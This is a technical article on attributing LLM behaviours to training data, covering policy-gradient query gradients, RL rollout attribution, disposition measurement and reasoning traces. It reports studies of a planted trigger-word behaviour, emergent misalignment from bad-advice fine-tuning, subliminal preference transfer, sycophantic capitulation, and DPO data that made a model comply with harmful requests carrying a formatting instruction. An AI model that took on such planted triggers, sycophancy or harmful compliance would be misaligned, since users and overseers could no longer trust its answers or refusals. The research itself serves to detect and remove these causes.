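The surrogate and the metric can come apart completely when there are many right answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, give the pass rate of generated code as an example. Suppose a model writes the reference program with probability 0.02, some other working program with probability 0.38, and a broken one with probability 0.60. Two invented training examples have these effects:

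| | Pass rate | Log-probability of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A moves 0.01 from the reference to other working programs | stays at 40% | falls by 0.69 |
| B moves 0.10 from broken programs to other working ones | rises to 50% | doesn't change |

The log-probability makes A look harmful and B look irrelevant. Long answers are a problem even when only one answer is correct, because a single wrong token can break a program but contributes only one of many terms to the log-probability.

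Averaging log-probabilities over questions also gives the most weight to questions the model gets badly wrong, whereas accuracy can change only on questions where the model's top two answers are close in probability.

For open-ended replies, where no single answer is correct, a surrogate can compare a better reply with a worse one. *ROSE* (2025) selects fine-tuning data by its influence on such a preference loss, the logistic loss on a margin. Training on the selected 5% gave results competitive with training on the full dataset.

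### The gradient of an expected score

One sampled score has no gradient, but the average score over everything the model might write does. Let R(y) be the score of completion y. The expected score on prompt x is

J(θ) = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y)

Only the probabilities depend on θ. Since ∇p = p∇log p,

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇p(y | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

This is the score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning researchers call REINFORCE or the policy gradient. The analyst samples completions from the model, scores them, and averages the gradients of their log-probabilities, each multiplied by the completion's score. The judge can be a person or a program, because the formula doesn't include the gradient of R.

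If there are only a few possible outputs, as in a multiple-choice test, the analyst can compute the sum exactly. If the right option scores 1 and the others score 0, J is the probability of the right option. This differs from accuracy on a benchmark that takes the model's most likely answer. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and two wrong options 0.3 each, accuracy on that question is 1 and J is 0.4.

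Subtracting a baseline b from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

E[b ∇log p(y | x)] = b Σ_y ∇p(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The baseline can differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the sampled completion.

Suppose a judge scores four completions 8, 2, 6 and 0. Their mean is 4, so the centred weights are +4, −2, +2 and −4, and the query gradient is

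¼(4g₁ − 2g₂ + 2g₃ − 4g₄)

where g₁ to g₄ are the gradients of the four log-probabilities. Because influence is linear in f, a document's score on the expected reward is the same weighted average of its scores on the four completions. Here are two invented documents:

| | Scored 8 | Scored 2 | Scored 6 | Scored 0 | Total with raw scores | Total with centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
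| Document B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A makes all four completions more likely, both good and bad. This general boost would average out over many samples, because A can't make every possible completion more likely, but with only four samples it puts A first on the raw scores. Centring removes the boost, and B then ranks first.

Strictly, the mean of the four scores breaks the rule about b, because it includes each completion's own score. The resulting gradient is on average three quarters of the true one, which doesn't affect the ranking for one prompt. Subtracting the mean of the other three scores from each score removes the bias and gives weights of +5.33, −2.67, +2.67 and −5.33.

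GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, also divides the centred scores by their standard deviation. Scores of 5.1, 4.9, 5.1 and 4.9 for one prompt then get weights of 1 and −1, the same as scores of 10, 0, 10 and 0 for another. An average over prompts therefore gives tiny differences in quality as much weight as large ones, and it is no longer the gradient of the average score.

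### Noise and unanimous groups

An estimate from a handful of completions is noisy, and subtracting a baseline from the score usually reduces the noise, but not always. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and the wrong answer otherwise, and these score 1 and 0. The true slope of the expected score with respect to the log-odds is 0.09. Without a baseline, each right answer contributes 0.1 to the estimate and each wrong answer contributes 0. With a baseline of 0.9, the contributions are 0.01 and 0.81. Both estimates average 0.09, but the second depends almost entirely on whether the completions include the rare wrong answer.

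If all the completions for a prompt get the same score, every centred weight is zero, and so is every document's influence score. These zeros are not evidence of where the behaviour came from, because the sample contains no contrast to attribute. This happens often when a behaviour is very common or very rare. If a model is right 95% of the time, 81% of groups of four completions will be all correct. If a behaviour appears in 1% of replies, 96% of such groups won't contain it at all. Sampling more completions per prompt helps, as does choosing prompts on which the model's results vary.

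More samples won't remove a judge's bias. If the judge gives long replies higher scores, documents that encourage long replies will rank highly. That ranking is correct, because those documents do raise the judge's score.

### Robot success and non-differentiable metrics

*CUPID* uses the score-function estimator on robots that learn from human demonstrations. It runs the trained robot and gives each run a return of 1 for success or −1 for failure. To score a demonstration, it adds up the demonstration's influence on the log-probability of each action in a run, multiplies the sum by the run's return, and averages over runs. This average estimates how the demonstration affects the robot's success, rather than how well the robot copies people, which is what the training loss measures.

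CUPID used 25 runs for attribution on a real robot arm. In one task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls more often came with a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Retraining on the demonstrations that CUPID selected raised its success rate to 84%. Each rate comes from 25 test runs, so its standard error is up to 10 points, much smaller than the 40-point gain.

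In another task, the robot could tuck a bin under a shelf by sliding it or by picking it up, and two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding was unreliable. The robot always slid the bin and failed every time, but after curation it succeeded in 84–88% of runs.

That result is impressive but puzzling, because every run used for attribution had a return of −1. A centred estimator would have given zero. Even without centring, an estimate that uses exact log-probabilities should average to zero over many runs, by the same algebra that allows a baseline to be subtracted. CUPID's scores on this task were therefore probably closer to an ordinary attribution of the robot's actions, with the sign reversed. Removing the demonstrations behind those actions worked because the other strategy in the data was good. If it had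 been worse, the same scores would have been a poor guide to which demonstrations to remove.

CUPID needs fewer runs than the noise might suggest, because choosing data requires only a rough ranking. In simulation, with up to 100 runs available, the ranking settled after 25–50 runs on two tasks and 50–100 on a harder two-arm task. On the simulated tasks, a competing method kept demonstrations that people had rated higher in quality, but robots trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better.

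Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning language models on instructions. Their data selection method, NICE, uses a policy gradient on validation prompts as the query gradient. The prompts don't need reference answers when a reward model is the judge. NICE outperformed methods that select data by validation loss, and models trained on its subsets were often better than models trained on the full dataset.

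The details of an implementation can change what it measures. DataFlex's *NICE Selector Usage Guide* (2025) describes an independent version of NICE that compares ordinary loss gradients for the training examples with policy gradients for the validation prompts. Its example configuration samples four completions per prompt. It normalises the gradients before averaging the similarities, so a prompt whose completions scored almost the same can count as much as a prompt where one completion scored clearly higher. It also samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If the code then differentiates the ordinary log-probability, the completions come from a slightly different distribution from the one in the formula.

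### Completions from another model

Reusing old completions is tempting because sampling new ones is slow. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues timed one training step of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025). Sampling the completions took 320 seconds, and the forward and backward passes took 36 seconds.

But if another model q wrote the completions, the uncorrected average estimates

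Σ_y q(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x)

which is generally not ∇J. Suppose there are two answers and both score 1, so the expected score is 1 whatever the model does. The model gives the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The true gradient is zero. The uncorrected average has a slope of 0.80 with respect to the log-odds of the second answer, so documents that make the model write like the other one get credit for raising a reward that can't rise. Centring happens to fix this case because the scores agree. When they differ, the completions still appear in the wrong proportions.

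The exact correction multiplies each completion's term by p(y | x)/q(y | x). This ratio is a product over tokens, so a ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens multiplies to more than 17,000, and a few completions can outweigh the rest. Zhu and colleagues instead correct each token by its own ratio, which keeps the weights from growing too large but ignores how likely the current model is to have written the preceding text. They reuse completions from the model at the start of training and rely on a penalty that keeps the trained model close to it.

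The CROPI method repeatedly selects the 10% of maths problems whose policy gradients best match those of validation problems. On the two benchmarks it targeted, average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.5% in 500 steps, while training on all the problems took 1,000 steps to reach 69.4%. On four other benchmarks, CROPI was slightly behind training on all the problems after 500 steps and ahead after 1,000. The paper's headline speed-up of 2.66 times is measured in training steps, so it leaves out the time spent choosing problems.

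### Attribution within reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are scored outputs of the model, called rollouts. A rollout's gradient depends on its advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. Several recent methods take the dot product of that gradient with a validation gradient. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) does this to filter rollouts and reports that noise in the validation set makes the resulting scores less accurate. *GradAlign* (2026) selects training problems and periodically recomputes the validation gradients, because the model generating the data keeps changing.

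The measurement in Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, comes from earlier work by Hu and colleagues:

f(θ) = E_ref[Â(s, a) log π_θ(a | s)]

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, Â is the action's estimated advantage, and the situations and actions come from a fixed reference policy. When the reference is the current model, the gradient of f is the policy gradient. But the value of f is not the expected reward, and the two can diverge as the model changes. To check attribution scores against reward, a researcher has to sample new outputs from the retrained model and score them.

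Liu and colleagues also follow a rollout's influence beyond its own training round. Removing a rollout changes both later updates and the policy that collects later data. On two simulated control tasks, with two rounds of training, their estimator had LDS values of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference. Two rounds are too few to settle whether this holds over a long run, although Liu and colleagues also derive a bound under which the gap grows slowly. Filtering data with a method based on these scores improved on standard training, both on control tasks and in training meant to make a language model less toxic.

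*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) gives a good reason for caution. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by rewarding it early in GRPO training for writing the nonsense word "QZXBT" when the prompt contained "frobnitz". The rewarded rollouts were a real cause for attribution to find. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without them cut the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing as many random rollouts had no effect.

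Attribution methods seemed to find the planted bonus. The share of rewarded rollouts in their selections was over four times what chance would give. But ranking training steps by gradient length, without using a query, did about as well, and it matched or beat the best attribution method on two of three training runs. This happened because a group whose rollouts all score the same contributes no gradient. The bonus made scores differ, so steps that contained rewarded rollouts tended to have larger gradients.

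Within a group, the results varied by chance between training runs and between samples of rollouts. For each of the three runs, Nautiyal measured how often the gradient direction ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it, after adjusting for the text's fluency. The figures were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. With new rollouts sampled from the second model, its figure fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Anyone attributing a reward should therefore repeat the analysis with new samples, and if possible with new training runs, before trusting a list of top rollouts.

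The choice of query mattered more consistently. A query gradient taken at the trigger word where it occurred in real replies had cosines of 0.11 to 0.30 with the trigger-token gradient across all three runs. When the query instead placed the word artificially at the start of a reply, the cosines were near zero or negative.

### Fitting the score to retrained models

The remaining option is a datamodel whose output is the metric itself, such as accuracy, a judge's average or a robot's success rate. It needs no gradient. If M_j is the score of the model trained on the random subset D_j, for j from 1 to m, the regression chooses one coefficient τ_i per training example to minimise

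Σ_j (M_j − Σ_{i∈D_j} τ_i)²

The difficulty is the number of training runs required. Suppose scores vary between retrained models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and including one example raises the score by 1 point. If each example is in half of the subsets, the estimate of its effect after m runs has a standard error of about 20/√m points. Reducing this to half a point takes 1,600 runs, and many individual examples have much smaller effects.

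In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) compared this direct approach with a surrogate. In a simulated task where a robot arm has to move an object past a wall, they fitted one datamodel to the success rate in actual runs and another to the loss on a few held-out demonstrations, which requires no runs of the robot. They used each datamodel to select the best 10% of a dataset that mixed expert and poor demonstrations, then trained a new robot on that selection. Selecting with the held-out loss lowered the success rate only slightly. Replacing the regression with the exact gradient of that loss through training lowered it a little further but was much faster. Robots trained on the selected data succeeded about seven times as often as one trained on the full dataset.

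This is better evidence for a surrogate than a correlation between loss and success would be, because it compares the robots that result from each choice of measurement. Dass and colleagues acknowledge that validation loss is often a noisy predictor of success in robotics. It may have been good enough here because the selection had to separate useful demonstrations from clearly bad or irrelevant ones. Across 50 simulated tasks, selecting data with the held-out loss improved performance by about 10% over the best competing methods.

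The regression was dropped for larger robot models because it would have needed too many training runs. Even the gradient version uses several times as much compute as training once on all the data. Whole demonstrations or segments of them are scored, since the effect of a single action is too small to measure reliably. Grouping data also makes the regression more practical for language models. An analyst who wants to know which of ten data sources raised a judge's score has only ten coefficients to estimate, although the answer won't identify individual documents.

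## Attributing a disposition measured over many prompts

A disposition, such as flattery or a readiness to give dangerous advice, shows as a rate or an average over many prompts. One flattering reply is weak evidence of it, yet influence functions commonly explain a single output, as *Concept Influence* points out. To measure a disposition, an analyst chooses a distribution q over prompts and a score R for replies, and takes the expected score over both:

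D(θ) = Σ_x q(x) J_x(θ), where J_x(θ) = Σ_y p(y | x) R(x, y)

The parameters affect the replies but not the choice of prompts, so q passes through the gradient unchanged:

∇D = Σ_x q(x) ∇J_x

The query gradient is therefore the weighted average of the gradients for the individual prompts. The analyst can estimate each prompt's gradient from sampled replies with the score-function estimator. A document's influence on D is the average of its influence on each prompt, with the same weights.

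Attributing a disposition measured over many prompts fails if the model's own behaviour determines which prompts count. Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). If they had tested each model only on the questions it got right, a training example could have changed the rate just by changing which questions were counted. They instead used 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly.

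### Building the prompt set

Blank and colleagues paired each question with 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand for immediate correction, because forceful objections made models give in more often. Six other objections, which named a wrong answer, made every model give in more often but mostly left the models' ranking unchanged. A sycophancy rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of prompts.

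Adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding replies per prompt. Suppose a behaviour appears in 45% of replies, and its rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 10 replies to each of 44 prompts, the estimated rate for prompts of this kind has a standard error of about 4.3 points. One reply to each of 440 prompts would cut this to 2.4, while 100 replies to each of the 44 would cut it only to 3.8. However, the analyst needs at least two replies per prompt to centre the scores within each prompt.

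A score can also depend on the model's ability to answer at all, as well as on its disposition. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, in a partly trained OLMo 3 model that they fine-tuned on chat data. Before fine-tuning, only 14.5% of the model's replies were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% afterwards. Suppose 40% of usable replies validated the user's feelings both before and after fine-tuning, and no unusable ones did. The overall rate would rise from 6% to 20%, and any document that taught the model to answer questions would seem to promote validation. Scoring only the usable replies avoids this, but the measurement is then a ratio of two expectations, and both contribute to its gradient.

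### Prompts that disagree and prompts that dominate

Two documents can affect a disposition in very different ways. Here are invented scores for flattery on two prompts, with two ways of weighting them:

| | Essay feedback | Business plan | Equal weights | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Document B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, B ranks first and A appears to have no effect. This ranking is correct for average flattery, but A strongly changes which users the model flatters. A overtakes B once essay feedback gets more than two thirds of the weight, so the weights should match how often each kind of prompt comes up in use, or how much harm the behaviour would do there. Keeping the score for each prompt lets the analyst see how a document's effect differs between prompts. Averaging absolute scores would also put A first, but it would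 raise the rank of documents with noisy scores too.

*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) calls this cancellation "compensation" and uses "dominance" for the opposite problem, in which a few large scores overshadow the rest. One of its remedies is to rank the training examples separately for each prompt and add up the ranks. A and B would then tie, since each comes first once. Summed ranks limit the effect of any one prompt, but they no longer estimate how much the average would change.

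Before scoring any training data, the analyst can compare the lengths of the prompts' gradients to check whether a few prompts are likely to dominate. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the overall size of the influence scores differed between queries by many orders of magnitude. Ranking the queries by gradient length gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size of their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories, a set of simple stories. If 43 prompts have gradients of length 1 and another has one of length 43, that prompt can count as much as all the others together. Kish's formula for effective sample size, (Σ‖g‖)²/Σ‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of a prompt's gradient, gives 3.9 prompts instead of 44.

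A gradient may be long because the model really is easier to change on that prompt, but its length can also reflect something irrelevant. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found that examples with more answer tokens consistently had shorter gradients, and it normalises gradients partly for this reason. *Influcoder* (2026) uses cosine similarity to keep examples with long gradients from counting too much.

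Capping the longest gradients is milder than scaling every prompt's gradient to unit length, which would also amplify prompts whose replies all scored about the same. The analyst can also drop the few prompts with the longest gradients and check whether the same documents still rank highest.

Some prompts should be held out of the query gradient and used only to test the retrained models. Otherwise, a filter may look successful because it removed documents that matter for a few particular questions. A random split does little to prevent this if the prompts are near-copies of one another, so holding out whole types of question is better.

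### Tracing emergent misalignment to bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of measurement to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and did the same with advice about cars and education.

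They measured misalignment with 44 prompts on everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. The questions include what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. They sampled 10 replies to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned).

For the query gradient, they used the score-function estimator with scores centred within each prompt, so prompts with mixed replies count for most.

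They report the share of replies that score below 3, which is a different function of the same scores. They say the average score gives qualitatively the same results.

They then removed part of the training data and retrained 12 times for each experiment, using four initialisations and three data orders. Repeated runs matter because a disposition can vary a lot between runs. In three runs with identical settings, Nautiyal's planted nonsense word appeared in the replies to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

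These are the results for career advice, with examples ranked by EK-FAC influence or by WildGuard, a classifier of harmful prompts and replies:

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | barely changed |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 47% |

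With 440 replies per model and 12 models, sampling the replies would add an error of only about 0.7 points, so a change of 5 or 10 points is unlikely to come from sampling alone. Plain gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC. An example's length and training loss predicted very little. Repeating examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

WildGuard labelled all of these examples unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked them by its log-probabilities, which were not designed for such fine distinctions. They therefore also tried a mixture of half good and half bad advice. On this mixture, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one with probability 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing those WildGuard ranked highest, so how harmful an example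 looks is an imperfect guide to how much it contributes to the disposition.

Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence score and trained on each group separately. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Between these extremes, the rate mostly followed the ranking. Training on low-influence examples still produced a misaligned model.

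Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned to give bad advice. Training on the least influential 20% cut misalignment within the training topic from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of these examples are also close to sensible. One of the ten least influential suggests that a business analyst moving into sales should practise pitches with friends, whereas one of the ten most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post at random. A judge's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did.

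**Fewer prompts and other question types.** Query gradients built from 22 or 36 of the 44 prompts gave almost the same results as the full set, but the evaluation still used all 44, so this isn't a strict held-out test. Transfer between question types is better evidence. Scores built from one type predicted misalignment on the other two, and matching the type gave only a small advantage. The three types therefore seem to share much of the same disposition, even though misalignment rates varied widely between questions and were generally highest for safety and harm.

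**Other models.** All the Qwen and Llama models that Paulo and colleagues tested also became misaligned, but not because of the same examples. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than using OLMo's own. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of one model, but between different models it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two topics. An analyst therefore can't assume that a list of bad examples found with a small model will work for a larger one.

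The study doesn't compare its measurement with a simpler one, such as the log-probability of the misaligned replies alone, so it shows that the centred judge score works but not how much the centring adds.

### A preference as an exact probability

Some dispositions can be measured without a judge or sampled replies. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied how a model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. In their main setup, they fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers could come to favour the same animal.

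Tang and colleagues gave the student 50 unfinished sentences, such as "My ideal animal is the", and averaged the exact probability that the next token was the animal's name. This works because they chose animals with single-token names and their models, which had no chat training, simply continue the text. The average has no sampling noise and has an ordinary gradient, so it could serve directly as a measurement function for attribution, though they used it only to compare models.

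Their use of prompts is worth copying. They trained the teacher on one set of 50 prompts, used a second set to select teachers, and used a third only to test students. To check whether the student had simply become more likely to name the animal whatever the prompt, they used another 20 prompts, such as "Two plus two is". They also trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference, and counted only the difference between each student and its control as transfer.

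For attribution, one could average the animal's log-odds over the preference prompts and subtract the average over the control prompts. Log-odds would be safer than probability because the animal's probability after "Two plus two is" is close to zero, and so is the gradient of that probability.

Even an exact probability can miss part of a disposition, because two teachers with about the same measured preference can differ in how much of it they pass on to a student. In a second setup, the teacher learned the preference from synthetic documents, and the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities. Moving the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about as biased as before, but the student acquired much less of the preference.

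### Activations as a measure of post-training behaviour

An analyst can also average differences in activations over many prompts, without computing gradients. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) used this method to compare OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training with DPO. The later model complied with some harmful requests that the earlier one refused, but only if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, it never complied when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request also included "(no more than 50 words)".

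Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 on which only the later model, and only with the formatting instruction, gave a harmful reply. They ran both models' replies through the earlier model, took the average activations a over each reply, and computed

v = (1/150) Σ_i [a(x_i, later reply) − a(x_i, earlier reply)]

Each training pair's score is the cosine between v and the same kind of difference, taken between the pair's preferred and rejected responses. The score measures similarity, so it doesn't predict how much removing the pair would change the behaviour.

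They tested the scores by retraining, with 100 replies to each of 120 separate prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

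The probe outperformed both an LLM judge and a gradient method when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two did better for the smallest removals. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, measured the preference data before any training took place. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in prompts and responses, then grouped related features into clusters. For each training pair i, u_{i,m} is how much more strongly the preferred response expresses response cluster m than the rejected one does. For prompt cluster k, they computed

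Δ_{k,m} = (mean of u_{i,m} over pairs whose prompts most strongly express k) − (mean over the other pairs)

A positive value predicts that training will increase m on prompts like k. A second, more global version starts from a cluster of responses and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalise them.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset, and compared the predicted changes with the actual changes in the model's replies. The global version accounted for 90% of the variance and the prompt-specific version for 58%. The global version also showed that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on safety tests. These results show that simple differences in the data predict much of what a model learns, but they don't show which preference pairs were responsible.

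### Behaviours confined to rare prompts

An average can hide a rare behaviour completely. In the OLMo 2 case, averaging over harmful requests without formatting instructions would have shown almost no change after DPO, leaving nothing to attribute.

Suppose a behaviour appears only on 0.1% of prompts. A document that raises its rate on those prompts by 50 percentage points raises the overall average by only 0.05 points, so it would rank below a document that raises the rate by 0.1 points on every prompt. A random sample of 100 prompts also has a 90% chance of containing none of the relevant ones, in which case the query gradient carries no direct information about the behaviour.

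Many of the clusters in Bhalla and colleagues' prompt-specific analysis were about this rare. They included sycophantic replies to physics questions and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects. A global analysis could average out such clusters, but once someone has found one, they can avoid this by defining q over its prompts alone.

Finding it is harder, because a search through many clusters will produce some large differences by chance. In the global version, Bhalla and colleagues kept only effects with the same sign in two separate halves of the data. Pure noise would pass that check half the time, so a new set of prompts is a better test.

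Even 150 prompts chosen for one behaviour can cover different forms of it. When Xiao and Aranguri looked for the four models whose responses did most damage, they made the most effective choice by comparing each training pair with all 150 vectors separately and taking the highest similarity, rather than by using the average vector v. A maximum can pick up a pair that strongly promotes one form of the behaviour, but it is also more sensitive to a single odd prompt.

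### When the whole dataset contributes

If every document contributes equally to a disposition, removing the top-ranked 10% has the same effect as removing a random 10%. Rosser and Lee ranked 25,000 training documents with an LLM judge, probes, activation differences and EK-FAC, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most of their seven behaviours, this worked no better than random removal, with refusal of harmful requests the clear exception. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of replies that used bold.

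Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out many of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model already had an assistant persona with these behaviours, and that almost any chat data elicits it. If so, the fine-tuning documents cause the behaviours largely because they are chat data, whatever their content.

They also tested their methods on a case with a known source, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones. Removing half the data at random lowered the misalignment rate from 18.7% to 13.9%. Using a judge to choose what to remove lowered it to zero, and using a probe lowered it to 2.7%, but using EK-FAC lowered it only to 12.2%. EK-FAC did little better than random removal even here, so its failure on the other behaviours is less informative than the failures of the judge and the probe.

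Blank and colleagues tried the probe method on sycophantic agreement, which rose from 12% to 32% during OLMo 3's DPO training. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs didn't reduce it. On its own, this is weak evidence that the cause is diffuse. The dataset has about 260,000 pairs, and roughly 75,000 random pairs from one part of it were enough to produce the full effect, so a filter could remove many of the worst pairs and still leave enough to produce it. Their other test is more convincing because, with OLMo's usual training settings, 25,000 pairs selected to promote sycophancy made a model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did.

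The behaviour came from the way the data had been made. In the part of the dataset responsible for most of the increase, a large model wrote all the preferred responses and a small one wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this part alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses gave 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no pair that openly showed sycophantic agreement. For a disposition like this, it makes more sense to attribute the average to groups of data, such as everything a given model wrote, than to rank individual examples.

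The numbers in Tang and colleagues' experiments are a more extreme case. The researchers replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, keeping only how often each number had come first in the teacher's sequences. This preserved 40–92% of the transferred preference in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Where the preference is transferred through these frequencies, any one sequence contributes very little.

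If fine-tuning mostly elicits a persona, that persona may come from the pretraining data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Retraining without those stories would show whether they caused the persona or merely resemble it.

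## Attributing reasoning traces and final answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Let x be the question, c the reasoning trace and a the final answer. Someone who asks where the answer came from can measure three different quantities:

- The joint measurement, log p(c, a | x), is the log-probability of the trace and answer together.
- The conditional measurement, log p(a | x, c), is the log-probability of the answer once this particular trace is in place.
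- The marginal measurement, log p(a | x) = log Σ_c p(c | x) p(a | x, c), is the log-probability of reaching the answer by any trace.

The joint measurement is the usual log-probability of a completion. It equals log p(c | x) + log p(a | x, c), so a document's joint score is its score on the trace plus its score on the answer given the trace.

### A long trace and a short answer

Suppose the trace has 100 tokens and the answer has 3. The model gives 80 of the trace tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other 20 a probability of 0.5. Given the trace, it gives each answer token 0.99. A document that raises the log-odds of every token by 0.1 then scores 1.08 on the trace and 0.003 on the answer, so 99.7% of its joint score comes from the trace. A document that affects only the answer can hardly score as high, because the answer's log-probability is already −0.03 and can't rise above zero.

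The conditional measurement isolates those three tokens but treats the trace as given. If the trace ends with "3 * 7 = 21", the answer "21" is mostly a copy of that result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that when a model reads a completed trace, its answer mostly follows explicit answer text in the trace and not the intermediate computation. The top documents might then be ones that teach the model to repeat the last result. Cutting the trace just before it first states the answer helps, but the measurement still doesn't measure what led the model to write "3 * 7".

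### The gradient over all traces

The marginal measurement includes the effect of training data on which traces the model writes. Its gradient follows in the same way as the one for a set of equivalent wordings, with traces in place of wordings:

∇log p(a | x) = Σ_c [p(c, a | x) / p(a | x)] ∇log p(c, a | x)

= Σ_c p(c | x, a) ∇log p(c, a | x)

This is an average of the gradients of whole trace-and-answer outputs, each weighted by the trace's probability given the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) derives it for training models, and *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) restates it. Both papers assume that the trace fully determines the answer, so only ∇log p(c | x) remains inside the average.

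Take the question (7 − 4) × 7. Suppose a model works out the brackets first with probability 0.5, expands them with probability 0.1, and ignores them with probability 0.4. The first two routes give 21 and the last gives −21. Given the answer 21, the two correct traces have weights of 5/6 and 1/6. Here are invented scores for two documents when the model happened to work out the brackets first:

| | Joint | Conditional | Marginal |
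|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook that prefers working out brackets to expanding them | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lesson on what goes wrong if you ignore brackets | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The textbook moves probability from one correct trace to the other, so it ranks first on the joint measurement without making the answer 21 more likely. The conditional scores are zero because each trace determines its answer.

As with wordings, an analyst can estimate this gradient by averaging over sampled outputs that end in a. It also equals a contrast:

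∇log p(a | x) = (1 − π)(ḡ_a − ḡ_other)

where π = p(a | x), ḡ_a is the average gradient of outputs that reach a, and ḡ_other is the average for the rest. For one question, this gives the same ranking as an expected reward of 1 for a and 0 for anything else. The contrast reduces noise, as centring does for judge scores. Phan and colleagues use a related subtraction, and the variance of their estimate goes to zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

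Rare answers are harder to measure because getting one useful trace takes 1/π samples on average. Phan and colleagues start with traces from a prompt that may reveal the right answer, then replace each one when the model reaches that answer without the hint. Simply averaging over the hinted traces would generally weight them wrongly.

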